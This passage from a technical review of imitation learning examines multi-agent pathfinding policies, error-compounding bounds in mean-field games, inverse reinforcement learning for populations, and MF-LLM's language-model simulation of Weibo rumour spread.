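| SILLM, no live traffic guidance | 42.3 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 22.5 | 53.7 | 44.1 |
| SILLM, best guidance for each map | 42.3 | 44.0 | 30.0 | 30.9 | 53.7 | 44.2 |
| Choe's policy | 42.3 | 44.2 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 54.2 | 47.5 |

SILLM beats the solver by a wide margin in three columns, but this is only partial evidence that an imitator can surpass its demonstrator. On the two city maps, most of the gain comes from live traffic guidance, in which a central computer plans routes around congestion. In the thesis *Scalable Imitation Learning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Jiang (2025) calls this guidance the main reason for SILLM's advantage over WPPL. Combining the guidance directly with WPPL took more than 10 seconds per step, too slow for real-time use. Jiang also writes that imitation "cannot surpass the expert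 when sufficient computational time is given".

In the last column, SILLM is about ten goals per step ahead even without traffic guidance, so guidance does not explain the lead. A possible reason is that WPPL made four improvement attempts per agent (40,000 for 10,000 agents), while the search made more than eight per agent during training. The policy may therefore have learned from better plans than WPPL could produce for all 10,000 agents.

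Under the simplest guidance, SILLM's collision-resolving rule alone achieved an average of 61% of the best throughput on each map, and adding the learned policy raised this to 80%. The ten thousand robots were simulated, but Jiang and colleagues also tested 10 real robots, using a motion-capture system to locate them. Vyaltsev and colleagues tested LC-MAPF on three real robots.

Jiang and colleagues chose imitation because reinforcement learning has to explore a vast number of joint actions, and their own attempt at reinforcement learning did worse. Choe's results weaken that argument. Choe trained policies on small maps with about a hundred agents, using the number of goals the whole population reached as the only task reward. They beat SILLM on all six maps, though only narrowly on some. One policy covers the warehouse and sorting centre and another covers the other four maps, whereas SILLM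 trains separately for each map. Choe also ran tests with up to 20,000 agents. When the reward is this easy to write and the simulator is exact, demonstrations no longer seem necessary for the best learned policies.

### Many agents, one demonstrator

Sorting these studies by the four meanings of scale gives a different picture from the headline numbers:

| Study | Agents in training | Most agents tested | Demonstrator | Data | Others each agent takes into account |
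|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-DAAC | 8 to 16 | 16 | One trained team per task | 50 to 200 recordings | Mainly one partner |
| MAPF-GPT | 16 to 32 | 256 | One program | 1 billion pairs | Up to 12 |
| MAPF-GPT-DDG | 32 in corrections | 1,048,576 | One program | The same, plus corrections | Up to 12 |
| SILLM | 600 | 10,000 | One program | 180 million pairs per map | Those in an 11 × 11 view |
| LC-MAPF | About 32 | 5,000 | One program | 750 million pairs | Up to 12 per round of messages |

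Messages can pass information along a chain of agents, so the last column somewhat understates LC-MAPF's reach. The number of agents has grown by a factor of 65,000 since 2020, but the demonstrator is still one program or one team.

A program is a convenient demonstrator because it can supply 400 corrections per training cycle, each covering 32 agents for 32 steps, which people could not realistically do. It also directs all the agents toward one aim, so there are no weak teammates to leave out.

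The demonstrator also does not have to be optimal. *HiMAP* (Tang, Berto and colleagues, 2024) imitated a solver set to stay within 20% of the optimal solution, on problems with 4 to 64 agents, but did not outperform the best learned methods. Jiang argues that solvers with such guarantees are too slow to provide demonstrations with many agents, which left earlier learners training with as few as eight. SILLM's demonstrator does not guarantee how close its solutions are to optimal, but it can handle hundreds of agents. A demonstrator that is less reliable on small problems may therefore be the better one to imitate on large ones, although SILLM's other improvements make it hard to tell how much the choice of demonstrator contributed.

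None of these studies combines a large population with demonstrators of mixed skill. Traffic data come closest, but they include no measure of the drivers' skill. In *MAPF-GPT*, Andreychuk and colleagues warn that adding low-quality recordings may make their models much worse, but they base this on earlier work with similar networks and do not test it.

Researchers could test this easily in pathfinding by mixing, in varying proportions, solutions that LaCAM found in a fraction of a second with ones it had refined for 10 seconds. The resulting dataset would resemble an archive of good and bad teams. Mixing skill *within* a team would take more work, because LaCAM plans for all agents at once and would have to plan around agents that do not follow its plan.

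## Do the guarantees survive in very large populations?

A pathfinding policy that works with a million agents in one test is not guaranteed to work in the next. To prove anything about populations of that size, researchers usually replace the individual agents with a statistical description of the crowd. This removes one problem of small groups, but it also shows that a crowd can amplify its members' errors.

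### A crowd that no single agent can move

A mean-field game describes what happens to a game with identical agents as their number grows without limit. It keeps track only of the mean field mₙ(s), the share of the population in state s at step n. One representative agent responds to these shares and is too small to change them. If everyone follows the policy π, the shares develop as

mₙ₊₁(s′) = Σ mₙ(s) πₙ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, mₙ),

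where the sum covers all states s and actions a. Real populations are finite, and a policy trained for one population size can do badly at another, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Population-Size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games*, show for simulated taxis.

In a small group, a deviating agent can lead the others into situations that the recordings never covered, but this cannot happen in a mean-field game because the population does not react to one agent. The bounds on the Nash gap in *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, Kolev and colleagues, 2023) therefore contain no coverage coefficient.

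If the crowd affects only rewards, imitation is about as hard as it is for a single agent. On a beach, for example, a crowd makes a spot less pleasant but doesn't stop anyone from walking there. Let r be the largest possible reward and K a measure of how strongly the crowd affects rewards. Over H steps, the Nash gap is at most H²(r + 2K)ε for cloning and H(r + 2K)ε for occupancy matching, where ε is the error at a single step. In the first bound, ε is the usual cloning error, and in the second it is the difference between the expert's and the learner's occupancies.

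### How a crowd amplifies errors

On a congested road, the crowd also affects how far each car gets. Let L measure the strength of this effect. If two crowds differ by d, the probabilities of an agent's next state differ by at most Ld. Let e(n) be the difference between the learned crowd and the demonstrators' crowd at step n, added up over all states. It is 0 if the crowds match and can never exceed 2. Three things contribute to the difference at the next step:

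- Some agents are already in the wrong place, which contributes at most e(n).
- The learned policy chooses different actions from the demonstrators', which contributes at most ε.
- Agents who are in the right place and choose the right action can still end up somewhere else, because the crowd around them is different. This contributes at most Le(n).

Together, these give

e(n + 1) ≤ (1 + L)e(n) + ε.

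If the crowds start identical, the bound after n steps is nε for L = 0 and ε((1 + L)ⁿ − 1)/L otherwise. After 20 steps, it is 20ε for L = 0 and about 187ε for L = 0.2. With ε = 0.01, the bound for L = 0.2 is about 1.87, close to the maximum possible difference of 2.

This is an upper bound, and Ramponi and colleagues do not prove that errors must grow this fast. They illustrate the mechanism with a game that has a good state and a bad one. Everyone starts in the good state and can choose to stay or leave. The bad state costs 1 per step, and nobody can get out of it. Even an agent that chooses to stay falls into the bad state with probability L times the share of the population already there. The demonstrators always stay, so none of them ever falls in. If a cloned policy leaves 1% of the time, a 20-step game turns out as follows:

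| | L = 0 | L = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents in the bad state at the end | 18% | 72% |
| Average loss compared with the demonstrators | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Most that one agent could gain by deviating | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Ramponi and colleagues treat the loss in the second row as the Nash gap, which overstates the gap when L is above zero. An agent that always chose to stay would still have a 66% chance of ending up in the bad state, because other agents' mistakes would move it there. The game shows that small errors can compound, but not that they give any agent a growing incentive to deviate. Here, unlike in the merge game, the value gap is larger than the Nash gap.

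### Matching the crowd that the learner creates

Earlier occupancy-matching methods for mean-field games trained the learner in a crowd that always behaved like the demonstrators. That reduces the task to single-agent imitation, but it ignores what happens once everyone uses the learned policy. Ramponi and colleagues propose a different objective,

min over π, max over f, of V_f(πᴱ, mᴱ) − V_f(π, m^π),

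where f is a reward of the kind a discriminator supplies, and V_f(π, m) is what an agent following π earns under f in the crowd m. The second term uses m^π, the crowd that forms when everyone follows π. Choosing π is then a problem of mean-field control, in which a planner picks one policy for the whole population and takes into account how the crowd will change.

The bound for this objective grows with the square of the horizon instead of exponentially. The table shows all three bounds, with examples for L = 0.2 and r = K = 1:

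| What the learner matches | Bound on the Nash gap | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (cloning) | (H²r + 2(1 + L)ᴴ(K + r)/L²)ε | 4,200ε | 8 billion × ε |
| Occupancy in the demonstrators' crowd | (Hr + 2(1 + L)ᴴ(K + r)/L)ε | 790ε | 1.7 billion × ε |
| Occupancy in the learner's own crowd | (H(r + 2K) + 3LrH²)ε | 300ε | 6,300ε |

With per-step rewards between −1 and 1, the total rewards of two policies can differ by at most 200 over 100 steps. The cloning bound is therefore informative only when ε is below about one in 40 million.

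However, ε measures a different error in each row. In the two-state game with L = 0.2, the cloned policy has a cloning error of only 0.02, but its occupancy error reaches about 1.4 when the whole population follows it. The ε in the third row already includes this compounding of errors, so the better bound helps only if training can make that ε small. Such training requires a simulator in which the whole population follows the learned policy.

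Ramponi and colleagues did not build such an algorithm, and Freihaut and colleagues note that minimising the Nash gap remained an open problem. In *Mean Field Correlated Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) offer a practical method, MFCIL, that trains a policy against a discriminator while the simulated population follows that policy. It also covers populations that respond to a shared signal, such as a navigation app's recommendations. Its bound grows roughly as H^1.5 × √ε, where ε is now the remaining value of the discriminator's objective, so halving the bound requires a fourfold reduction in ε.

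### Joining a crowd or replacing it

Training one agent to join a crowd of experts is much easier than training a replacement for the whole crowd. Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) prove in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* that a single cloned agent among experts loses at most H²rε, however strongly the crowd affects the dynamics. The experts still determine how the crowd behaves, so the cloned agent's errors do not spread.

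Their paper also allows for shocks that hit everyone at once, such as news that moves a financial market. Nobody can predict where the crowd will be, so good agents have to watch it and adjust. Errors can then spread in another way, because agents who see the wrong crowd also choose different actions. The cloning bound for a whole population grows with (1 + L + L_E)ᴴ, where L_E measures how strongly the experts react to the crowd. The bound for occupancy matching in the learner's own crowd stays quadratic.

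In one experiment, simulated holidaymakers are rewarded for being near a beach bar and avoiding crowds, while random events push everyone at certain spots along the beach. A learner that could not observe the crowd copied the experts' average action, regardless of whether the bar was full or empty. Learners that could observe it did better in all the settings tested. In a similar game with two nightclubs, they also came closer to an equilibrium, but their advantage in reward was less clear. The experts in these tests were policies the researchers had computed to be close to an equilibrium.

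### Crowds that make mistakes

The recurrence for e(n) does not depend on how good the demonstrators are, so a learner can track bad demonstrators as closely as good ones. The bounds on the Nash gap, however, assume that the demonstrators are in equilibrium. If they are not, the proof of Ramponi and colleagues still works, but the demonstrators' own Nash gap is added to the bound, as in small groups.

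In *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) try to recover the rewards behind imperfect behaviour. Their method, MF-AIRL, assumes that each demonstrator maximises its reward plus β times the entropy (randomness) of its choices. This is the noisy-rationality model again, with η = 1/β. When β = 0, demonstrators never choose an inferior action. MF-AIRL estimates the mean field from the recordings, holds it fixed, and trains a discriminator from which it extracts a reward.

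The tests covered five simulated tasks, including the spread of a virus and a game of choosing left or right. With demonstrations at β = 1, MF-AIRL came closer to the demonstrators than two earlier methods. One of these, MFIRL, assumes that demonstrators never choose an inferior action. The researchers then reduced the noise:

| Average return | Demonstrators | MF-AIRL | MFIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
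| Virus, β = 0 | −1.17 | −2.55 | −1.61 |
| Virus, β = 0.1 | −2.15 | −2.61 | −2.98 |
| Left-Right, β = 0 | −0.52 | −2.60 | −1.70 |
| Left-Right, β = 0.1 | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.96 |

MFIRL did better with perfect demonstrators and MF-AIRL with slightly noisy ones, and the same was true in the other three tasks. Each method therefore works best when its assumption about demonstrators' mistakes is correct. The noisy demonstrations came from the kind of equilibrium that MF-AIRL assumes, so the tests do not show how it would handle a bad habit shared by the whole population.

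The scores also measure how well one agent would do if it optimised the learned reward while the rest of the population behaved like the demonstrators. They do not measure what would happen if everyone optimised that reward, which is when errors can compound.

### What identical agents leave out

Suppose 10% of drivers always push in at a merge and 90% never do. In a model with identical drivers, each one would push in 10% of the time. The two populations look the same at a single merge, but over three merges, 10% of the real drivers push in every time, compared with 0.1% of the modelled ones. The model also has no separate group of reckless drivers to exclude, so a learner cannot use it to decide whom to imitate.

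Chen and colleagues suggest treating an agent's type as part of its state. This puts all types in one population, but it requires knowing each agent's type. PEMMFIRL, the method in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), instead infers the types from unlabelled recordings. One network estimates an agent's type from its recording, and another learns a reward for each type. Because the reward network could learn the same reward for every type, training also favours rewards that lead to recognisably different behaviour. In three simulated tasks, PEMMFIRL's policies were much closer to the demonstrators' than those of MF-AIRL, which fitted a single reward to all the demonstrators.

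However, PEMMFIRL gives each type its own mean field. If some taxi drivers prefer long trips and others short ones, each driver in the model responds only to drivers with the same preference, even though all of them compete for passengers on the same streets. Neither paper tests a single population in which hidden types interact.

The researchers applied PEMMFIRL to taxis, using a month of passenger records from part of Queens, New York, and assuming two types of driver. Average profit was 2.3% to 3.4% higher under its policy than under an earlier model's policy, and the number of passengers served was 0.4% to 0.7% lower than in the original data. The profits were simulated with a profit function that depends on the assumed driver types, so they do not show whether the model predicts what New York's drivers do.

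### Tests on records of real populations

Zhao and colleagues tested the models' predictions on records of Uber trips between six places in London. They scored each model by its log loss, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the traveller's choice), so lower is better. MFCIL scored between 0.05 and 1.60, depending on where the trip started. Two older methods, MFIRL and MF-AIRL, scored between 4.5 and 12.5, worse than the 1.8 from guessing uniformly among the six places. They evidently gave high probabilities to the wrong destinations, so beating them is weak evidence that MFCIL predicts well. A better baseline would be a table of how often people made each trip, which the London test does not include.

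Language models can simulate populations whose actions are written posts. *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fitted such a simulation to records from Weibo, a Chinese social network. The records cover about 4,500 events, such as the spread of a rumour, each with hundreds of users' responses in order. The simulation alternates between two language models. One writes a short summary of how the population is reacting, which serves as the mean field. The other writes the next users' posts based on their profiles and the summary.

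The first model learns to keep the information that helps predict the next posts and drop the rest. The second learns by behavioural cloning of the real posts. Each simulation starts with some real posts and then continues with generated ones.

To measure fidelity, Mi and colleagues had another language model classify real and simulated posts by features such as sentiment, stance and whether they spread a rumour. They then compared the shares of each category over time. The baseline in this table knows only the user's profile and the topic:

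| Measure | Baseline | MF-LLM | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between the shares | 0.966 | 0.512 | 47% |
| Wasserstein distance (how much the shares would have to shift) | 0.068 | 0.062 | 9% |
| Dynamic time warping (how well the trends line up over time) | 0.166 | 0.138 | 17% |
| Micro F1 (accuracy of the categories, higher is better) | 0.823 | 0.846 | 3% |

The 47% in the paper's abstract is the most favorable of these measures. KL divergence can become very large when a simulation almost never produces a behavior that people show, so correcting a few such omissions can greatly reduce it.

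A model that cloned posts without the summary as input predicted individual posts better than MF-LLM (loss of 2.42 against 2.90), but its simulated population was less realistic (KL divergence of 0.75 against 0.48). As in traffic simulation, accuracy on single recorded actions poorly predicts how a population will develop once the model responds to its own output.

Larger language models also did worse than smaller ones. Without fine-tuning, the KL divergence was 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.65 with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Mi and colleagues found that the larger models generated similar responses for all the simulated users, even though each had a different profile. All the models in this comparison are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

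The populations were small by mean-field standards, with up to 300 agents in the main test of the posts' meaning. In a debate about raising the retirement age, the simulation placed the peak of anger within three steps of the real one, while two of the baselines were more than 20 steps late. Over longer runs, small errors built up and the simulated population drifted from the record. The simulation also could not predict outside events. As one rumour spread, a burst of reposts without comment misled many users, and the simulation reproduced the resulting turning points only after the researchers inserted those reposts.

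Mi and colleagues also used the simulation to test ways of stopping a rumour. One intervention at step 34 slowed it only temporarily, but adding a second at step 80 stopped the rebound. The real data cover only what happened without these interventions, so they cannot confirm either prediction.
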